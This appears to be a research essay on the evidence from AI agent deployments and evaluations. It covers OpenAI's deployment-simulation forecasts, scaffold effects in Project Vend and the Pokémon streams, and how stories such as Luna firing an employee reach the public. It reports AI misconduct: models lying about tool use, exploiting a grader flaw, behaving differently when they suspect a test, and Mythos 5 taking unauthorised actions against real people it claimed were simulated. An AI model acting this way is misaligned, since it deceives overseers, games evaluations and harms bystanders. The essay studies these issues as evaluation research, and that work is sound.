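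Benchmark scores can understate what an agent can do because a benchmark with hundreds of tasks cannot afford to spend much on each. Carlini's C compiler cost about $20,000 to build, and spending that much on every task would cost millions. A person also cannot be on hand to help with every task.

A reader with only the score can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Reading the logs may reveal that a broken website caused half the failures, but publishing a repaired benchmark can take months. In the app experiment, by contrast, the team could fix such problems during rehearsals, before the run that counted.

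### Replaying real conversations

One way to get realistic situations is to take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
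2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have a grading model check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
4. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The last step is unusual because few safety evaluations produce a number that can later be proven wrong. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release. It then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts after release, but before looking at the results. It made the forecasts for three earlier models in hindsight.

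The researchers mainly compared the simulation with a set of "challenging prompts" that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in 7.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts drew none from either the old or the new model, so they predicted no change, but with GPT-5.4, extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 replies per 100,000. Without those three cases, the score would be 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. But the cases show a real weakness in the prompts, since a test on which every model scores zero cannot detect a rise.

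The real rates changed less in the other 14 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 8 of them, and the challenging prompts in 9. Neither was much better than chance, though getting the direction of a small change wrong seldom matters.

The simulation also produced actual rates. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
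|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows that lying about tools became three times as common, which the simulation forecast almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

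### Where the forecasts failed

The largest error in the table is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as its predecessor would have been off by a factor of about three.

Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than that simple assumption. It was closer in 11, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in the team's preregistered test). Its near-perfect forecast for lying about tools did not offset its misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

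Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between models, so predicting no change is often accurate. In the 11 categories that did change by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer than the no-change prediction in 8. However, selecting those categories puts the no-change prediction at a disadvantage, and nobody knows before release which categories will change.

The researchers report that they found two errors in their analysis after seeing the results. With the errors fixed, the simulation estimated rates better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8, and they say this result no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

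To find out why forecasts failed, researchers had GPT-5.4 redo conversations it had already had in real use. A faithful simulation should have produced the same rates of behaviour. Most of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so they came from the simulated environment and not from a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers find this encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation. It is more worrying for evaluations of agents, because the largest forecasting error involved a tool and agents do nearly everything through tools.

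A second experiment addressed that problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so another model simulated the tools' responses. A third model tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

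That is promising for coding agents, although each simulation covered only the final turn of a session. A month in Claudius's shop would also require simulated customers who remember last week's discounts. (Forked replay applies the same idea to one long run.)

OpenAI says that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including a case. Because of this limit, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests for rare, severe risks, which may well include blackmail. Its more recent *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, each with its own shortcomings.

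### Representative samples and memorable episodes

Both methods used prompts from real conversations, and the main difference was how the researchers chose them. OpenAI had picked the challenging prompts because earlier models had misbehaved in those conversations. The 12 out of 13 result therefore doesn't show that real life is a better guide than artificial tests, and it isn't in itself support for learning about agents from cafés and group chats.

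An episode from a public experiment is more like the challenging prompts, because someone noticed it when the agent did something wrong or strange. The rest of the log is also real, but it may not represent typical use, since few businesses ask a group of agents to play as many games as possible in a week.

Even a random sample represents only the use it came from. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. Misbehaviour rates also varied during the deployment of a single model. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though OpenAI also updated its system prompts during that time.

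When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of the company's own logs, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat were still right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders without access to a company's logs can therefore learn something from old public conversations, but less than the company can. No comparable test exists for the public logs of long-running agents. Such a test would use those logs to forecast how often a new agent misbehaves in a particular kind of work, then compare the forecast with the agent's actual behaviour.

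### When models suspect a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they rarely look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests were recognisable because they contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

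Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested during a task. In tests for scheming, where a model has a chance to pursue hidden aims, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned in 26.8% of cases that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Some newer models go further and treat their surroundings as fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated security tasks at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often talked about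 being tested.

A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. In the same paper, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so reading a model's reasoning may also become a less dependable check.

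A model's suspicion that it isn't in real use can distort a result in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that the surroundings are simulated and suspecting a test of conduct. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in real use because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. For example, an agent running the simulated shop in Vending-Bench considered skipping a payment because its customers were simulated. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may instead behave better than usual. Someone who knows only that a model "was aware of the test" therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower the measured rate of bad behaviour.

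*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found signs of the second effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The hazards that made it suspicious may also have been the easiest to recognise, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct but that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and it went ahead with the pour.

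A model's belief about what a test measures may matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests, whereas most people worry that models will behave better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but an accurate description of what the evaluation measured substantially improved its behaviour, and an inaccurate one worsened it.

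*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly concludes that different beliefs about a test affect behaviour differently. It recommends that evaluators report which beliefs occur rather than try to reduce a single overall rate of awareness.

A small experiment suggests that some of the newest models are more sensitive to such cues. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task that offers the model a forbidden shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line mentions behaviour as well as a benchmark, so it also hints at what the test measures, which fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding.

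Fable 5.2 also did well on peralice's own set of such traps, cheating about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have a flaw, it exploited the flaw. This is only one task, and peralice calls the investigation, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, a test built around an obvious temptation would make the model look more honest than it is.

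Developers do not always report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes their results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its behavioural audit. In 43% of them, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because nobody can correct the audit's results without this information.

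Developers can help identify unrealistic tests by comparing how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for safety evaluations and reports similar rates, except in tests where users try to talk the model out of its rules. The comparison would miss suspicion that the model never puts into words.

### Suspicion in real settings

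An agent in a real setting may not treat it as real. In AI Village, where agents use real websites and email real people, Gemini 3 Pro described its surroundings as a simulation. We therefore can't assume that public experiments are free of evaluation awareness. Some real users also write things that look like tests. Williams and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for evaluations, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

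A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test, while describing them in its reasoning as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated the situation in a closed simulation. When they asked the model directly, it often answered that continuing would harm a real person, but when they let it resume the task from the same point, it continued. A question-and-answer test of the model's judgement would have poorly predicted its behaviour in the middle of a long task.

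The researchers also ran newer models through a hundred similar simulated scenarios. Later Anthropic models misbehaved much less, but they recognised alignment tests much more often, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment.

They suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in what they call motivated reasoning. Its clearly invalid arguments about whether the people were real all supported the conclusion that they were simulated, which let it carry on with the task. If they are right, the model's belief in a simulation was partly an excuse, and a model that makes such excuses in a test may also make them in real use. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has said that nothing around it is real. By that standard, the Vending-Bench agent's reasoning about its simulated customers is a warning about how it might treat real ones.

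## How much of the behaviour comes from the scaffold and not the model?

Mythos 5 recognised the harm in one context and carried on with the task in another, and only the text around the model had changed.

Every action in an agent's log depends on the model, prompt, tools, memory and schedule, but people usually attribute it to the model alone. Anthropic titled its first report on the shop *Can Claude run a small shop?*, but in it attributed many of the mistakes to missing tools and prompts that needed more care.

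### Two phases of one shop

Anthropic tried to fix those mistakes in the second phase of Project Vend, and the shop's finances improved. By then, almost everything about the shop had changed:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Purchase costs | Not always in view | Always visible in the inventory system |
| Customer records | Claudius's own notes | A system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders |
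| Web access | Search | Better search, plus a browser for checking prices and deliveries |
| Quotes | Often made without research | Required checks of price and delivery time |
| Payment | No payment links | Links that let Claudius collect money before ordering |
| Other agents | None | A CEO, Seymour Cash, and a merchandise designer, Clothius |
| Locations | One in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one each in New York and London |
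| Customers | Keen to haggle | Starting to tire of haggling |

Andon Labs also made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes with logos on them by buying a laser etching machine, which was part of neither the model nor the scaffold.

Even one of these changes is hard to judge. Anthropic added the CEO agent, Seymour, to set targets for Claudius and stop it from giving so much away. Afterwards, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer, but approved about eight times as many requests as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both gave up the revenue entirely. It doesn't report the sums, so the extra refunds and credits may have cost more than the shop saved on discounts.

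Seymour wasn't solely responsible for the fall in discounts either, because Anthropic also used better prompts to discourage them. The company thinks the shop may have started to make money despite having Seymour as CEO. On some nights, Seymour and Claudius messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped this.

### Why nobody can divide the credit

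Suppose Anthropic had changed only the model and the scaffold. To measure the effects of these changes, it would have needed four shops, one for each combination of old and new. Let *M* be the extra profit from putting the new model in the old scaffold, *S* the extra profit from giving the old model the new scaffold, and *I* any further gain or loss from making both changes together. The improvement from the original shop to the final one is then *M* + *S* + *I*. Project Vend ran only the original and final shops, so its results can give this total but not the three separate values.

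The combined effect could easily be large. The old model might have ignored the purchase costs even with access to them, and the new model might have priced badly without them. In that case, neither change would have helped alone, and the improvement could not be divided between them.

The table lists nine changes, which allow 512 combinations of old and new. Ten well-chosen combinations would be enough to estimate each change's effect if the changes didn't affect one another, but some of them probably did. Anthropic points out that Seymour, the CEO, shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, so a CEO running on a different model might have helped more.

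The timing of the changes gives a little evidence of the scaffold's effect. Anthropic's chart of the shop's profits marks when Claudius got its customer records and when new machines opened. However, the company kept adjusting the setup throughout and says the phases were not completely distinct. The chart also combines profits from all locations, so a new machine in London could raise the total even if Claudius ran each shop no better than before.

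Anthropic nevertheless says the required checks were among the most effective changes. Claudius had to research a product before quoting a price and delivery time, which tended to make its quotes more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits. The company also credits the research tools, better prompts and Clothius, whose separate job left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. These judgements are plausible, since staff could see Claudius check a price and then quote a sensible one. They explain why particular mistakes became rarer but don't measure how much each change added to profits.

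The best evidence of the model's influence is that Claudius was still easy to manipulate after two model upgrades, new tools and the addition of a manager. A weakness that persists through several scaffolds probably comes from the model's training, as Anthropic suspects, though all the models here were Anthropic's and most of the customers were its staff.

### Pokémon with different maps

Viewers of the Pokémon streams wanted to compare models from different companies, but different people had also built the scaffolds. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, built the scaffold for Claude Plays Pokémon. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he recalls spending "some ungodly number of hours tinkering" with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still took nearly 80 hours to find its way out of a cave called Mt. Moon.

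By April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far in an almost identical game, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Google staff promoted this as a success for Gemini. Joel Z, the independent engineer who ran the Gemini stream, said that it did not show Gemini was better. Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, agreed with him for several reasons:

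- **Maps.** Gemini received a map in text form and more detailed labels on its screenshots. Both models were bad at reading the screen, so this was a substantial advantage.
- **Route-finding.** Claude had a tool that moved it to any valid spot on the screen. Gemini could consult a second copy of itself that planned routes. Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better tool, but a reader replied that Gemini's could plan a route halfway across a map, which made mazes far easier.
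- **Changes during the run.** Joel was still developing the scaffold while Gemini played. He added the route-planning copy on 14 April, and Gemini then solved a maze with its help.

Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs, perhaps a year's work, and that new models would be out by then.

Several models have since finished a Pokémon game, but their results are no easier to compare. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, describe the scaffolds roughly as they were in mid-2025:

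| Stream | Information besides the screen | Tools | Memory | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Location, walkable tiles, team statistics | Route-finder, knowledge base | Summaries in files | Small part of the game in 35,000 actions |
| GPT | Location, team statistics, money, tile colours | Buttons, a map the model builds itself | Goal tracker, notepad | GPT-5 finished *Red* in 6,470 steps |
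| Gemini | Positions of objects, properties of tiles | Tools it writes itself, code, route-planning agent | Notepad, map markers | Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* in 406 hours |

Nobody can convert hours into steps without more information, and the projects don't even define a step or an action in the same way.

A later version of Claude also finished the game. *On getting unstuck* attributes this partly to scaffolding, such as a tool for saving screenshots, but mostly to a better model. That may be right, but the scaffolding and the model had both changed, so the result alone can't show how much each contributed.

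A stronger comparison came in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only raw screenshots. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the same game even when given helpful tools. If a newer model does better with less help, the help can't explain the improvement.

Anthropic does not say how many attempts or steps this took, so the result shows only that it is possible. It also doesn't show that Fable 5 found its own way through the game. In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger qingze describes a similar screenshot-only run in which Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it. qingze attributes half of the model's fluent play to memorised walkthroughs. That knowledge comes from the model, not the scaffold, but it would be much less useful in an unfamiliar game.

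### Did standardised versions settle it?

Researchers have also put several models in the same scaffold. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.3 on *Pokémon Red* over three attempts, compared with 63.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 38.9 for GPT-4o. Gemini therefore still led Claude when both used the same scaffold. However, the models received the game as text, so they didn't have to read the screen, which Bradshaw thought might be the main obstacle on the streams. When they also received screenshots, Claude's score rose to 72.2 and Gemini's stayed the same.

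Karten and colleagues tested five newer models on the first part of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes. The streams had paused the game between moves, but in this test it kept running while the models reasoned, which put slow models at a disadvantage. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions, so their ranking depends on the measure used.

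These tests show which model does best in a particular scaffold, but not how much of the 406-hour playthrough was due to Gemini and how much to Joel's tools. Karten and colleagues found that without any scaffold, the models they tested made effectively no progress. Scaffolds made for programming, such as Claude Code, also failed to keep the same models on track for thousands of moves. At that time, an agent needed both a capable model and a suitable scaffold, so it makes little sense to ask what share each contributed.

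### Measuring the scaffold's effect

Constructed evaluations also combine a model with a scaffold, but researchers can change one and repeat the task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

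Online Mind2Web, a benchmark for using websites, had two scaffolds. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A tester who used only one scaffold would therefore have favoured one company's models without meaning to. Scaffolds made for a specific benchmark also tended to beat a general-purpose one, doing better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench.

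Not every comparison in the study isolates the scaffold. To show how much scaffolds affect cost, it compares a $171 run of GPT-5 with SeeAct to a $1,577 run of Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which differed in accuracy by only two percentage points. Because the model changed along with the scaffold, it may explain much of the cost difference.

The logs also showed failures that looked like the model's fault but came from the scaffold. One benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they were not answering, and the benchmark graded the explanation as a wrong answer. Another scaffold contained examples from the test it was meant for, so the team discarded its results.

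Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *WildClawBench*, gave four models the same 60 practical tasks in four scaffolds. The scores are percentages:

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 50.7 |
| GLM 5 | 42.6 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 46.4 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

MiMo V2 Pro's score varies by 18 points depending on the scaffold. It ranks last in Claude Code but second in Hermes Agent, where it nearly matches GPT-5.4's score in Claude Code.

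A complete table like this lets us calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, which we can't do with Project Vend. In an analysis of variance, the model accounts for about 64% of the variation and the scaffold for 22%. The rest comes from particular pairings of the two and from chance. Without GPT-5.4, the model's share falls to 14% and the scaffold's rises to 68%, because the other three models are much closer to one another in ability. The shares therefore depend on which models and scaffolds are compared.

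### One model, two scores

A difference in memory alone can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

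ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do, and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. Someone who used only the adapted setup would have concluded that the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score.

In November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup. It reached 100% only in the adapted one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Its best score in the standard setup was 7.6 points higher than its predecessor's, but in the adapted setup the predecessor had left almost no room for improvement.

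The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overcorrects by giving the harness (another name for a scaffold) all the credit. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning, but the model still has to produce it.

Scaffolds don't always make this much difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that replacing METR's default scaffolds with these two popular ones did not greatly change the length of the tasks that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could complete. A scaffold probably matters most when it gives the model something it needs for the task and would otherwise lack, such as a memory of its earlier reasoning.

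### What a screen and a mouse can hide

In AI Village, most agents work through a screen and a mouse. Tekofsky warns that such a general setup may hide what they can do. For example, an agent may struggle to find the right buttons in Gmail even if it could easily send an email through a direct connection to the mail service. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two weeks of trouble with its T-shirt shop are therefore weak evidence of how well it could run a shop through a text interface.

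The setup also contributed to Gemini's behaviour. With fewer misclicks, it would have had fewer "bugs" to complain about and might never have published its plea for help.

The operators retired Grok 4, a model from xAI, because it could not work out how to call the Village's tools. This failure shows a mismatch between the model and this scaffold, but it is little evidence of what Grok 4 could have done with a different scaffold.

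Most Village agents share the same basic scaffold, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the Pokémon streams. But the comparison still favours models that are good with a mouse and models that aren't easily distracted by the other agents, which are also part of the scaffold. In a few side experiments, the operators gave one of the Village's goals to a single agent, which typically achieved about as much as the whole group.

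### When the whole system is the right thing to judge

One reply to all this is that people use products, in which the model comes with prompts, tools and memory, rather than bare models, so researchers should observe the products. OpenAI took a similar view in August 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company argued that benchmarks always measure the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need the standard setup, but it now also reports scores from other setups.

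For people who use or are affected by a particular system, what matters is how the whole system behaves, whether the cause is the scaffold or the model. An office manager deciding whether to install Claudius needs to know whether it will lose money, whatever the reason. A charity that receives a false email is no better off if the prompt was at fault. A company choosing between two finished products should also test them as sold, with all their tools.

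It doesn't work for deciding whether a new model is better than the old one, or whether a different product built on the same model will behave the same way. It also doesn't help determine whether a problem would be fixed by Anthropic changing how it trains Claude or by Andon Labs rewriting the shop's prompts.

Even when the whole system is what matters, the system tested has to be the one people will actually use. Few offices will use a snack-selling agent managed by Seymour Cash, and by the end of phase two Claudius itself no longer had the setup it started with.

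## Who selects the episodes that reach the public, and what do they gain?

People remember Claudius for its imaginary blazer, and few have heard about the days when it just sold drinks. As the vending machines improved, they produced fewer stories. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, telling a business conference that after six months the machine "was doing so well that it started to become a bit boring". By then the company had moved on to a store and a café.

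An episode usually goes through several rounds of selection before the public hears of it. The agent keeps its own records, the operator reads part of the log and writes a summary, journalists pick what will interest their readers, and maintainers of incident databases collect the resulting news reports. Each has to leave out nearly everything, and what they keep is not a random sample.

### Rare behaviour in many runs

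If a behaviour has probability *p* of occurring in a run, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A behaviour with a 2% chance per run has an 87% chance of occurring at least once in 100 runs. Someone who watches 100 runs and publishes only the strangest will probably have an example to show, although about 98 of the runs did not contain the behaviour.

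A reader who hears about one case from 100 runs learns very little about how often the behaviour occurs. A behaviour that occurs in half of all runs would almost certainly appear at least once in 100, but one that occurs in 2% of runs probably would too. At least one case is only about 1.15 times as likely at the higher rate. If the operator adds that two of the 100 runs showed the behaviour, the range of compatible rates narrows to between 0.2% and 7%.

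The same formula works for many kinds of behaviour within a single run. If an agent might do any of fifty things that would each make a good story, and each has an independent 2% chance of happening in a run, then 64% of runs will contain at least one of them. So an operator with one shop can still have a strange story to tell. AI Village gave 19 models 16 goals between April and December 2025, which created many chances for something odd to happen.

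Benchmarks offer even more chances to find a striking episode. Andon Labs runs its simulated vending business hundreds of times to see what a model does, according to the Sources newsletter piece *What happens when AI runs a store*. A behaviour with a 2% chance of appearing in each run is 99.8% likely to appear at least once in 300 runs. A striking transcript from a benchmark is therefore no better evidence of how often a behaviour occurs than a striking week in a café, but the benchmark's owner can count the other runs and publish the number.

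### How Luna came to fire someone

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced on social media that "an AI boss has fired a human employee", which it said was the first case it knew of. The boss was Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, the company's San Francisco store. TIME published the story as an exclusive, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), but The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* credits Business Insider with the first report.

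The published accounts of the logs give a longer sequence of events:

1. Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired the employee. Three unannounced late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and repeated lateness after that would bring dismissal. These details come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's article.
2. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the store 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17.
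3. The handbook dropped out of Luna's working memory. Other employees recalled that it had told staff not to worry too much about lateness, according to IT之家's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME's report.
4. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to find the handbook, reread it and assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
5. Luna recommended a formal warning.
6. The staff member told Luna that people had already spoken to the employee several times, without effect. Luna then decided on dismissal.
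7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had advised that a conversation would be best.

People influenced the outcome at two points. A question led Luna to notice the lateness, and new information changed its recommendation from a warning to dismissal. The logs therefore show that a language model may recommend dismissing someone after a person shows it the rules and tells it that talking has failed. They are poor evidence that Luna would have done so unprompted, since it had let the lateness go on for months.

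Step 2 also shows that events can be filtered before any human summarizes them. Luna's own record had the employee late for 26% of shifts, but the true figure was 74%. Anyone who studies an agent through its notes sees events as the agent recorded them, including errors like this one.

The accounts differ on who gave the earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. IT之家 attributes the earlier talks to Andon Labs' staff, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* likewise describes a staff member telling Luna about them. Both versions could be true, but the first suggests a manager that escalates slowly, while the second suggests one that hardly reacts.

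Headlines shortened the story in different ways. The headline of InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026) called Claude a harsh boss, but the article itself described Claude as too soft at first. The Next Web's headline also mentioned that Luna needed a reminder of its own rules. An employee told Pirate Wires, in *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

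Petersson's remarks support both readings. He said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, but he also warned that developers are training models to be "more ruthless". The remarks are consistent, since the first is about Luna and the second is about future models, but a journalist with room for one quotation has to choose between them.

### From the newspapers to a database

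The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. An AI system writes the entries, and a notice warns readers not to treat them as the OECD's official views. The full title of the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) continues "Leading to Financial Losses", as if the dismissal had cost the store money.

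Most of the store's loss came before the dismissal in July. Its bank balance fell from about $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, and about 86% of that fall had happened by late June. Rent caused the largest drop up to June. The entry still lists the loss as harm caused by the AI's limited memory and poor decisions. Luna may well have wasted money, but Andon Labs signed the lease and says it never expected the store to make a profit.

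The OECD's April entry on the same store, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists three articles. All three have the same date, and two have the same NBC News headline, so other sites probably copied one piece of reporting. A researcher who judged how well established an incident was by the number of articles would count one visit to the store three times.

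Such databases are useful for finding cases. They can't supply rates, because nobody files an entry for an AI-run shop where nothing happened.

### Which model fired the employee?

The Next Web reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A week later, TechFeed's summary named Claude Opus 4.8, though it also dated the store's opening to 2025, a year too early. The OECD's April entry named models from both Anthropic and Google. By December, a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) showed the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the screen at the store's counter.

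Several of these may be right for different dates. Andon Labs had used three versions of Claude in the store by late June, and the lateness went on for months. One version may have written the handbook, another overlooked the late arrivals, and a third recommended the dismissal. In that case, "forgot its own rules" is true of Luna as a system but not of any single model, because the last version could only have known the rules from notes an earlier one left. The published accounts don't show which version took each action, but a log that named the model for each one would.

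Until someone publishes that, the dismissal says little about how strict or lenient any particular version of Claude is.

### What the operators gain

Andon Labs' main business is evaluating models for AI labs before their release, according to Sources, and AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* (2026) also describes AI labs as the company's main customers. A famous shop is good publicity for that business. The shop also uses its fame to promote itself, and an archived Andon Market home page has a banner listing the New York Times, USA Today, NBC News and the local station KRON4. Andon Labs requires customers to telephone Luna to pay, which isn't technically necessary, because it wants them to experience an AI checkout.

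*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under Luna's name, acknowledges that this effect is limited: "The novelty brings people in once."

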